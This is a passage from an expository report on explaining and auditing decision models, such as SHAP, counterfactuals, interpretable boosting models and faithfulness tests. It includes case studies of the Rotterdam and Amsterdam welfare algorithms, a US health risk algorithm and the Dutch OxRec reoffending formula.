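*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* rewrites this problem so that model-training software can solve it. The software minimises λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *y′* is the desired score. The first term penalises missing that score, and the software increases λ until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*.

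For the loan applicant, correcting income alone gives 0.6 and correcting debt alone gives 0.5. Both are above the cut-off, so there are two valid counterfactuals: "with a good income, you would have got the loan" and "with low debt, you would have got the loan".

The change the search returns depends on how it measures distance. Suppose a person would need to earn £10,000 more a year to have a good income, or owe £6,000 less to have low debt. Measured in pounds, the change in debt is smaller, so the search returns debt. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £3,000, the distance is 1 for income and 2 for debt, so the search returns income.

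This choice could decide whether the applicant discovers a mistake. Suppose the file lists a debt that the applicant repaid last year. If the bank sends only the income counterfactual, the explanation is true but gives the applicant no reason to check the debt entry. The proposal recommends giving people several different counterfactuals, and it describes helping people check their data for errors as an important use of the method.

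A poor measure of distance can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. With plain squared distance, one student needed a previous grade average of 8.4 and another needed −1.6. Adjusting the distance for how much each input typically varies brought the values back into the normal range.

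A counterfactual also guarantees less than it seems to. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in the bank who is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with 14,000. She saves for two years and applies again. She assumes that the model will treat a 34-year-old the same way and that having more than 14,000 would do no harm, but with a complex model either assumption could be false. They propose that banks state which other changes would leave the counterfactual valid. Only someone with good access to the model can work this out.

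An outsider with black-box access can find counterfactuals by trial and error, even if the bank reveals only its decisions. But a counterfactual shows only some of the inputs that mattered. The law-school network treated black students worse, and their counterfactuals often included a change of race, while those for white students did not. So a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

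### Effect curves for the whole model

A regulator wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general. A *partial dependence* curve shows how the average score changes as one input changes. To draw it for income, the analyst gives every applicant in a sample a low income, leaves the rest of each file alone, and averages the scores. The analyst then repeats this for each other level of income:

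$$\hat{f}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S, x_{C,i})$$

In this formula, *x_S* is the income under test and *x_C,i* is everything else in applicant *i*'s file.

If half of the bank's applicants have high debt, the average score across all applicants is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 with low incomes and (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 with good incomes. The curve therefore rises by 0.4, although a good income adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant with low debt and 0.5 to the score of one with high debt. The average for low incomes is also below the cut-off, which might lead a regulator to think that the bank refuses everyone with a low income.

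Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each person, called an *individual conditional expectation* curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In one of their simulations, an input raised the prediction for about half the cases and lowered it for the rest, so the average curve was nearly flat and the input looked irrelevant. A lending model that favoured older people in one group and penalised them in another could look harmless in the same way.

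Parallel individual curves suggest that the input affects everyone's prediction in the same way, while curves that spread out or cross show an interaction, meaning that the input's effect depends on other inputs. The applicant's own curve runs from 0.1 to 0.6 and crosses the cut-off, so it also shows the income counterfactual, which is the income at which the decision would change.

Both kinds of curve need black-box access and a realistic sample of applicants, which an outsider may struggle to get. Changing one input for everybody can produce files unlike any real person's, and the model's scores for those may mean little. The curves also show only one or two inputs at a time, so an auditor has to know which inputs to examine.

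### Models that need no separate explanation

The bank could avoid post-hoc explanations by using an interpretable model, as lenders have done for decades with *scorecards*. As Sudjianto and Burakov describe, the developer divides each characteristic into bands and gives each band a *weight of evidence*, based on how common that band is among people who defaulted compared with people who repaid. If 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers had high debt, the weight for high debt would be the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The developer then uses a regression to determine how much each characteristic counts, and converts the results into points that anyone can add up.

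A scorecard can't reproduce the loan model because it only adds points. The closest simple table starts at 0.15, adds 0.4 for a good income and adds 0.3 for low debt. Each of its four scores is off by 0.05. That changes little for our applicant, but someone with a low income and low debt drops from 0.5 to 0.45, which is exactly the lowest passing score. Real scorecards usually add log odds rather than scores, but the same limit applies unless the developer creates a combined category for low income with high debt.

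An *explainable boosting machine* can include the interaction. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe it as a sum of curves, one for each input, plus extra terms for selected pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The left-hand side is the prediction, which the function *g* converts to a suitable scale. Training cycles through the inputs, making a tiny adjustment for one input at a time, so that their order makes no difference. The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To score someone, the computer looks up one value in each table and adds the values.

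Such a model could represent the loan scores exactly. It would start at 0.8, subtract 0.3 for low income and 0.2 for high debt, then subtract another 0.2 for having both, which gives the applicant 0.1. The interaction is a separate term in this model, whereas the Shapley values hide it by splitting it equally between the two inputs, changing income from −0.3 to −0.4 and debt from −0.2 to −0.3.

This openness may reduce accuracy only slightly. Nori and colleagues compared models on five datasets, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect ranking. On about 285,000 records for detecting credit fraud, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.975 and XGBoost, a popular but opaque method, scored 0.981. Ordinary logistic regression, which is older and simpler than either, scored 0.979. Five datasets are too few to show that the difference is always small, but a bank that says it needs an opaque model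 should have to show how much accuracy it gains.

An auditor's most basic question is what rule the bank applied, and an interpretable model shows that rule directly. However, the auditor needs access to the model, and a bank can keep a scorecard as secret as a neural network. Nobody can take in hundreds of inputs at once, even if each one is simple. Some designs are also only partly interpretable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) combines a logistic regression with a correction from a more complex model. When an applicant's score depends mainly on the correction, the regression no longer explains the result, so the paper uses TreeSHAP instead.

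### When postcode stands in for ethnicity

Suppose a bank's model has no input for ethnicity but does use postcode, and people of different ethnic groups tend to live in different places. None of these methods, used in the ordinary way, will include ethnicity in its explanation. SHAP and LIME will give a number to postcode, a counterfactual may show that the decision would have changed if the applicant had lived elsewhere, and a scorecard will list points for each district. These explanations can all be accurate, and an auditor could still miss the discrimination.

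One version of SHAP can attribute part of a score to ethnicity even when the model doesn't use it. For example, a lender might score people by postcode alone, giving 0.7 to those in the north of a city and 0.3 to those in the south. Half of its applicants live in each area. Half belong to an ethnic minority, and 80% of those live in the south. The average score is 0.5, so a minority applicant from the south scores 0.2 below average.

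The usual version, *interventional* SHAP, changes inputs independently of one another. Changing ethnicity doesn't affect the score, so ethnicity gets 0 and postcode gets −0.2. *Conditional* SHAP measures how learning each fact changes the score an observer would expect. An observer who knows only that the applicant belongs to the minority would expect a score of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, which is 0.12 below average. If the observer already knows the postcode, learning the applicant's ethnicity doesn't change the expected score. Averaging over the two orders in which the observer could learn these facts gives −0.06 for ethnicity and −0.14 for postcode.

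Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use. For loans, they found that applicants who changed the inputs ranked highest by the interventional version reduced their predicted risk much faster than those who followed the conditional version. A refused applicant is therefore better off with the interventional version. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may learn more from the conditional one, but needs data on ethnicity to run it.

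With that data, the auditor can take the simpler option of comparing approval rates. At a cut-off of 0.45, the postcode lender approves 20% of minority applicants and 80% of everyone else. These rates are much stronger evidence of a problem than an attribution of −0.06, and they are easier to explain to a court.

These methods still don't settle whether a model is using postcode as a substitute for ethnicity. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes whether postcode could act as a substitute from whether a model uses it as one. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) tests for such use by searching the model's code for an intermediate step that both predicts ethnicity and affects the decision. This requires white-box access, and someone still has to judge whether the use is acceptable. The substitute may also be hard to spot, because several inputs can reveal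 ethnicity together even if none does alone (*Now You See Me Now You Don't*, 2026).

### The methods side by side

| Method | Auditor's question | Access needed | Result in the loan model | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How much did each input add to the gap from a baseline? | Scores and baseline data; for TreeSHAP, the model too | Income −0.4, debt −0.3 | What changing one input would do |
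| LIME | Which inputs matter for files like this one? | Scores for many altered files | About −0.43 and −0.33 | Interactions |
| Anchors | Which facts were enough for the decision? | Decisions on many altered files | Low income and high debt | How close the applicant came |
| Counterfactual search | What change would have reversed the decision? | Scores or decisions on altered files | Good income, or low debt | Everything else that counted |
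| Partial dependence | How does an input affect scores on average? | Scores and a realistic sample of applicants | Good income adds 0.4 | Differences between people |
| Individual curves | Does the input affect everyone alike? | Scores and a realistic sample of applicants | Good income adds 0.3 or 0.5 | Many inputs changing at once |
| Interpretable model | What rule did the bank apply? | The model itself | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1 | Whether the rule is justified |

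## What explanations have contributed to audits of real systems

An auditor could check the loan model from the last section by writing down all four of its scores. Real systems can have hundreds of inputs, and their owners rarely let outsiders examine them. But auditors of four real systems have published enough detail to trace each finding to its evidence. Two of these systems selected welfare claimants in Dutch cities for investigation, one selected American patients for extra care, and one estimated how likely Dutch suspects and offenders were to reoffend.

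### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model, which it had built with the consultancy Accenture, to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model consisted of 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients got a risk score between 0 and 1, and on average the city investigated the 1,000 with the highest scores.

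According to the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, Accenture had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and a Rotterdam alderman had told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports set out to test these claims. After nearly two years of records requests and negotiations, it had obtained the code, the city's ranking of the inputs by importance, internal performance reports and the model itself. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but accidentally left it in the source code of a page of charts. None of the dozens of other cities the journalists contacted gave them this much.

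The journalists made two comparisons for each attribute. For gender, they first compared the scores of the real men and women in the data. Then they made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. An analyst draws a partial dependence curve the same way. The first comparison shows which groups the model flags most, and the second shows how much of that is due to the attribute itself.

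The results could differ widely. Parents appeared in the highest-scoring tenth almost 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. But when the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Comparing real people understated the effect of gender. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics must have been lowering their scores relative to men's. When the journalists repeated the tests on artificial data designed to resemble the real data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, even though being a woman still raised the score. An auditor who had only the flagging rates might have concluded that the model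 treated men slightly worse. This finding depended on an explanation method more clearly than any other from Rotterdam.

Language had a larger effect. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when every input on Dutch proficiency was set to poor as when every one was set to strong. This test alone can't show that language is a proxy for ethnicity, so the journalists also relied on national figures, in which 51% of people on municipal benefits had a non-Western migration background and 9% had a Western one. They also cited the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination.

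The journalists identified more than 130 rules about which inputs had to change together, to avoid creating impossible people, such as a parent with no children. Some odd combinations probably remained. They also changed several attributes at once, and the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

The city's importance ranking put age first, with nearly three times the influence of the next input. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880, so relying this heavily on age may not have been justified. The model gave its highest scores to young people, despite having been trained on so few of them. Nobody could have learned this from the ranking, because it gives the weight of each input but not the amount of data behind it.

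Rotterdam withheld the results of past fraud investigations, so the journalists could not tell whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Arguably the most damaging finding came from the city's internal reports, which showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing".

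Rotterdam accepted the journalists' findings on bias and said its own tests had similar results. WIRED, which took part in the investigation, reports that the city had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

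Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. They had unusually good access through a large academic hospital. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, what it was designed to predict, and what later happened to the patients.

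The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

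The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But health systems were using predicted cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The researchers attribute this difference to barriers such as poverty and mistrust, and to how the health system treats Black patients.

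If a reviewer had run SHAP on this algorithm, the explanation for a high-scoring patient might have listed last year's costs, several diagnoses and some medicines. Even if entirely accurate, it would have explained only the cost prediction, which was not at fault. A reviewer who saw past spending near the top of the list might have asked whether spending was a good measure of illness, but would have needed the medical records to find out.

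Doctors reviewing individual patients didn't fix the problem either. The hospital gave doctors background information on patients who scored above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolling those patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that this share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

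To test their diagnosis, the researchers trained new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted cost and 26.7% in the one that predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. This test uses the same logic as a counterfactual explanation, but it shows what would have happened if the developers had made a different choice. Only someone with the data to retrain the model can run such a test.

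The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead, and the excess fell to 7,758.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid the scandals that welfare algorithms had caused elsewhere in the Netherlands. Its system, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and flagged those that an investigator should look at. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model whose lookup tables anyone can read. The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city wrote in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms,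 that the model made clear which data had led to a flag.

Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents, code and data, and the city complied immediately. The journalists could score invented applicants themselves, but the city kept the data on real applicants, ran the journalists' tests on it and sent back totals for each group. The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

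Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
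| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, correcting the disparity on one measure tends to worsen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

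Nobody could have produced this table by reading the model, because nationality was not an input and the model had no lookup table for it. Comparing the two groups required each applicant's nationality and the results of the re-examination.

The city then retrained the model, giving past cases more or less weight depending on nationality and outcome. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

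In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the retrained model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigating.

The lookup tables had not changed since the successful test, so any given application would have had the same explanation before and during the pilot. The applicants, however, were different. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which would account for the extra flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since 1,600 applications is not many once they are split into groups. The measure of bias is also imperfect because it relies on investigators'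 judgements of which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that these were subjective.

Smart Check therefore suggests that an interpretable model is not enough. Interpretability made the system easier for outsiders to examine, and none of the failures came from the city misunderstanding its own formula. But the evidence that ended the project was counts of people, which the city could collect only by using the model on real applicants.

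Making the model readable also did not win the support of the people it would affect. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but still opposed the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Explaining how the system works does not answer this objection, which is about whether the city should use such a system at all.

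The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, saying it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager had wanted to test for about another year. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, still says the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

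### An official audit of a reoffending formula

The Dutch probation service uses a formula called OxRec to estimate how likely someone is to commit another offence. Staff used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and its results appear in the advice courts receive. The formula turns 13 facts about a person, such as age and drug use, into a probability and a label of low, medium or high risk. It is simple enough that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use it in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

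OxRec's developers had published the whole formula, with every weight. When the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security compared the probation service's software with it, the two did not match. The inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), lists three errors that had been there since the service began using OxRec in 2018:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round.
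- It counted anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Because of the swapped formulas, this mistake happened to do no further harm.
- For general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The service had also left out migration background and severe mental illness without recalculating the other weights. The software treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, and gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data were migrants.

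The inspectorate simulated every possible combination of inputs with and without these faults. It estimated that OxRec gave the wrong risk label for general reoffending in about 21% of cases, and that the label was too low about twice as often as it was too high. For violent reoffending, it estimated that about 6% of labels were wrong. These estimates come from simulated people, so the shares among real suspects and offenders may differ.

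OxRec was an interpretable model, but that did not protect anyone. A lawyer who used the published formula to explain a client's score would have been explaining a calculation that the software never made. Applying SHAP to the software would have described the actual calculation faithfully, but a slightly low weight for drug problems would not have looked like a mistake. Changing one input might have worked better. The software rated prisoners as less likely to reoffend than non-prisoners with the same answers, which might have made a tester suspicious. The tester would still have needed the published formula to confirm the error.

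Probation staff were unlikely to notice, because the software did not show them the weights. They could depart from OxRec's result if they gave reasons, but their final judgement matched it 78% of the time. A training podcast had told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss.

The inspectorate did use one figure about an input's influence. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied, in an article written with one of OxRec's developers, that the score had minimal impact, changing the probabilities by only 0–2% on average. Under the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' criteria, an organisation may use a likely stand-in for ethnicity only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the predictions. The inspectorate reasoned that an input with so little impact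 probably does not meet this condition.

This argument is sensible, but an input that rarely changes OxRec's score could still matter for accuracy in the cases where it does. Testing OxRec with and without the neighbourhood score would have shown how much that input contributed to accuracy. The service had never done this for the neighbourhood score or for income, which the inspectorate also considered a likely stand-in for ethnicity.

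OxRec has since been put on hold. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security told parliament that the aim is to resume using it once all the improvements have been made.

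## Whether an explanation describes the model truthfully

OxRec's published formula gave a clear and sensible explanation of people's scores, but not a true one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *faithful* explanations, which match the model's reasoning, from *plausible* ones, which people find convincing. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who is considering a reoffending score, because the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

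Faithfulness is also separate from the model's quality. The explanation that listed "Posting" looked silly because the classifier was bad and did use that word to recognise atheists. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that people who see a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault. An auditor who discards every explanation that looks wrong will discard some of the most useful ones.

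Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want testers of faithfulness to leave human judgement out. People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they knew that reasoning, they wouldn't need the explanation. Better user performance with explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting wrong answers, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

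In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) found explanations that resembled people's reasons but did not truthfully describe how the model worked. They assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that justify the right answer. For articles about clinical trials, they ranked words by *attention*, a set of weights inside the network that many researchers had treated as a built-in explanation. This ranking scored 0.506 for agreement with the human markings, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scored 0.014. But deleting the words with the most attention changed the model's confidence no more than deleting random words did.

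### Removing the inputs that supposedly mattered

Deleting words in this way is a *perturbation test*. If an explanation picks out the inputs that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into formulas:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

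Here *x* is the whole input, *r* is the part the explanation picks out, and *m*(·)*ⱼ* is the probability the model gives to its original answer, *j*. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the explanation ranks words, the tester can repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and average the results.

In the loan model, the applicant's score of 0.1 can be read as a score of 0.9 for refusal. Suppose we remove an input by replacing it with its value in the best profile. An explanation that names only low income then has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. An explanation that names only high debt has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.5. Income is the better single reason on both measures, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

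Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different results. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy has perfect sufficiency, since the bankruptcy alone would have led to the refusal. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the default would have led to the refusal anyway. The explanation is true if the applicant takes it to mean that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal, but false if they take it to mean that they would have got the loan without the bankruptcy.

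A third measure, *infidelity*, tests the numbers in an attribution and not just the choice of inputs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The tester makes a change *I* to the input, uses the attribution *φ* to predict how much the score *s* will move, and averages the squared errors over many changes. The table shows the results for the refused applicant using two attributions, the SHAP values and the effects of improving each input alone.

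| Change to the file | Actual rise in score | SHAP's prediction | Prediction from single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good income | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low debt | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Changing one input at a time will make the single effects look perfect and SHAP slightly wrong, while always changing both will make SHAP look perfect. Some tests, including several in the online catalogue of metrics from the German research centre DFKI, check only whether the attributions add up to the total change in output. SHAP passes these tests by design, so passing is little evidence in its favour.

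Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three faithfulness criteria (comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity) can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to gaps in the general idea of faithfulness rather than to faulty measurement. The idea doesn't specify what an explanation is supposed to assert, which altered inputs are relevant, or how to combine the results, so testers have to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. The paper also examines one US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons in a loan refusal notice, and concludes that the notice's purpose and rules settle only some of these choices. A regulator therefore learns very little if a bank reports only that its explanations scored well for faithfulness.

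Perturbation tests can also mislead because the altered input may be unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a sentence with a fifth of its words missing or a loan file with the income blanked out. The output may then change because the input is strange, even if the deleted part was unimportant.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the best-known remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester blanks out the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered data, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from blanking out random inputs. Because the new model is trained on data with blanks, their unfamiliarity no longer lowers its accuracy. But each measurement requires a full training run, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) warns of a bias when the values used as blanks differ from the baseline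 that the attribution assumed.

A more basic problem for accountability is that the retrained model is not the one that refused the loan. If income and occupation carry much the same information, a model retrained without income can use occupation instead. Its accuracy will hardly fall, even if the original model relied on income alone.

Later tests have tried to avoid retraining. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that one of them, ROAD, fills deleted areas with estimated content because its developers found that the shape of a deleted area can itself reveal the answer. How well this works depends on the quality of the estimates.

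### Tests on models with known workings

A tester can also build a model whose workings are known and check whether the explanation method recovers them, without deleting anything. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) provides a set of such models, each with matching data. In some, inputs interact or cancel each other out, and in others the output jumps suddenly. They work like the small tests that programmers run on each part of a program. A method that fails on a model this simple deserves suspicion, though one that passes may still fail on a bank's much larger model.

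Knowing a model completely doesn't always settle which attribution is right. Suppose a bank's model gives everyone with a good income a score of 1. If income is low, the model uses debt, giving 1 for low debt and 0 for high debt. An applicant with a good income and high debt scores 1, and debt plays no part in that score. But if the baseline consists of all four combinations of income and debt, each equally common, SHAP attributes 0.375 to income and −0.125 to debt.

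*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives more examples in which irrelevant inputs get some of the credit, and calls the results misleading. SHAP's −0.125 is correct as a measure of how debt affects scores across all the profiles used for comparison, but an applicant who sees a negative number beside "debt" will probably think the bank counted their debt against them.

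### Destroying what the model has learned

Randomisation tests start with the real model and replace its learned weights with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this layer by layer to image classifiers, and checked whether it changed which parts of the picture the explanation methods highlighted. If the highlighting stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't be showing what the network learned.

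Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same highlighting throughout. The highlighting did change for GradCAM and for plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM also failed a second test, which compared explanations for a properly trained network with those for a network trained on shuffled labels that it could only memorise.

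Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Its pictures closely resembled those of some explanation methods. Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method for neural networks, still highlighted the outline of the bird in the photograph after much of the network had become random. The positive and negative values no longer matched the originals, but someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

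These results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and this time guided backpropagation passed. If a picture contains one obvious object, a good method may highlight it whatever the weights are, and so fail the test. Passing doesn't prove much either, because a method that produced new random numbers each time the weights changed would also pass.

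### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

So far the failures have belonged to particular methods or tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole family of methods can be useless for certain questions, even when the computer calculates the attributions perfectly. The main theorem has four premises:

1. The method is *complete*. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, or Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].
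2. The method is *linear*. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own function.
3. The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.
4. The model comes from a rich class, which can behave in one way near the applicant and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

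SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the first two premises. Suppose a user has only the attribution and wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. According to the theorem, the user's worst-case chance of being right if the truth is "raise" and their worst-case chance if it is "lower" cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with 0.5 in each case, so the attribution does not guarantee the user anything better than a guess.

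Two models can give the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change in input. Suppose each model scores people on income alone, giving 0.3 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 0.7 to a baseline person who earns £50,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference between these scores, −0.4, regardless of the scores at other incomes. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income, so an extra £2,000 raises the applicant's score to 0.34. In the second, the score falls steadily from 0.4 at £25,000 to 0.2 at £35,000 before rising to 0.7 at £50,000, so an extra £2,000 lowers the applicant's score to 0.26.

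The theorem applies to questions about how the model behaves near a given case. Bilodeau and colleagues work out two of these: which direction to change an input for a better result, and whether the output responds at all to an input, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem doesn't affect the question SHAP was built to answer, which is how to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. Nor does it apply to simple linear models, whose behaviour most methods recover correctly.

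To test whether the theorem's worst case also arises in real models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and asked both questions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. These results are stronger evidence against using SHAP to advise applicants than the theorem alone, though they cover only neural networks and not the tree-based models that many lenders prefer.

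Direct testing escapes the result because the theorem limits only people who see nothing but the attribution. A tester who submits the file again with £2,000 more income observes the behaviour in question, and needs a single query. Finding out whether *any* small change to an input matters takes more. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and, after *n* random queries, detects a real effect with probability

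$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where *δ* is how far the tester varies the input, *ε* is the smallest effect worth detecting, and *L* is the fastest the output can change. With *L* = 1, a 5% variation and a 1% effect, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. Testing ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. The guarantee also fails for models whose scores jump, as those made of decision trees do, because no finite *L* exists.

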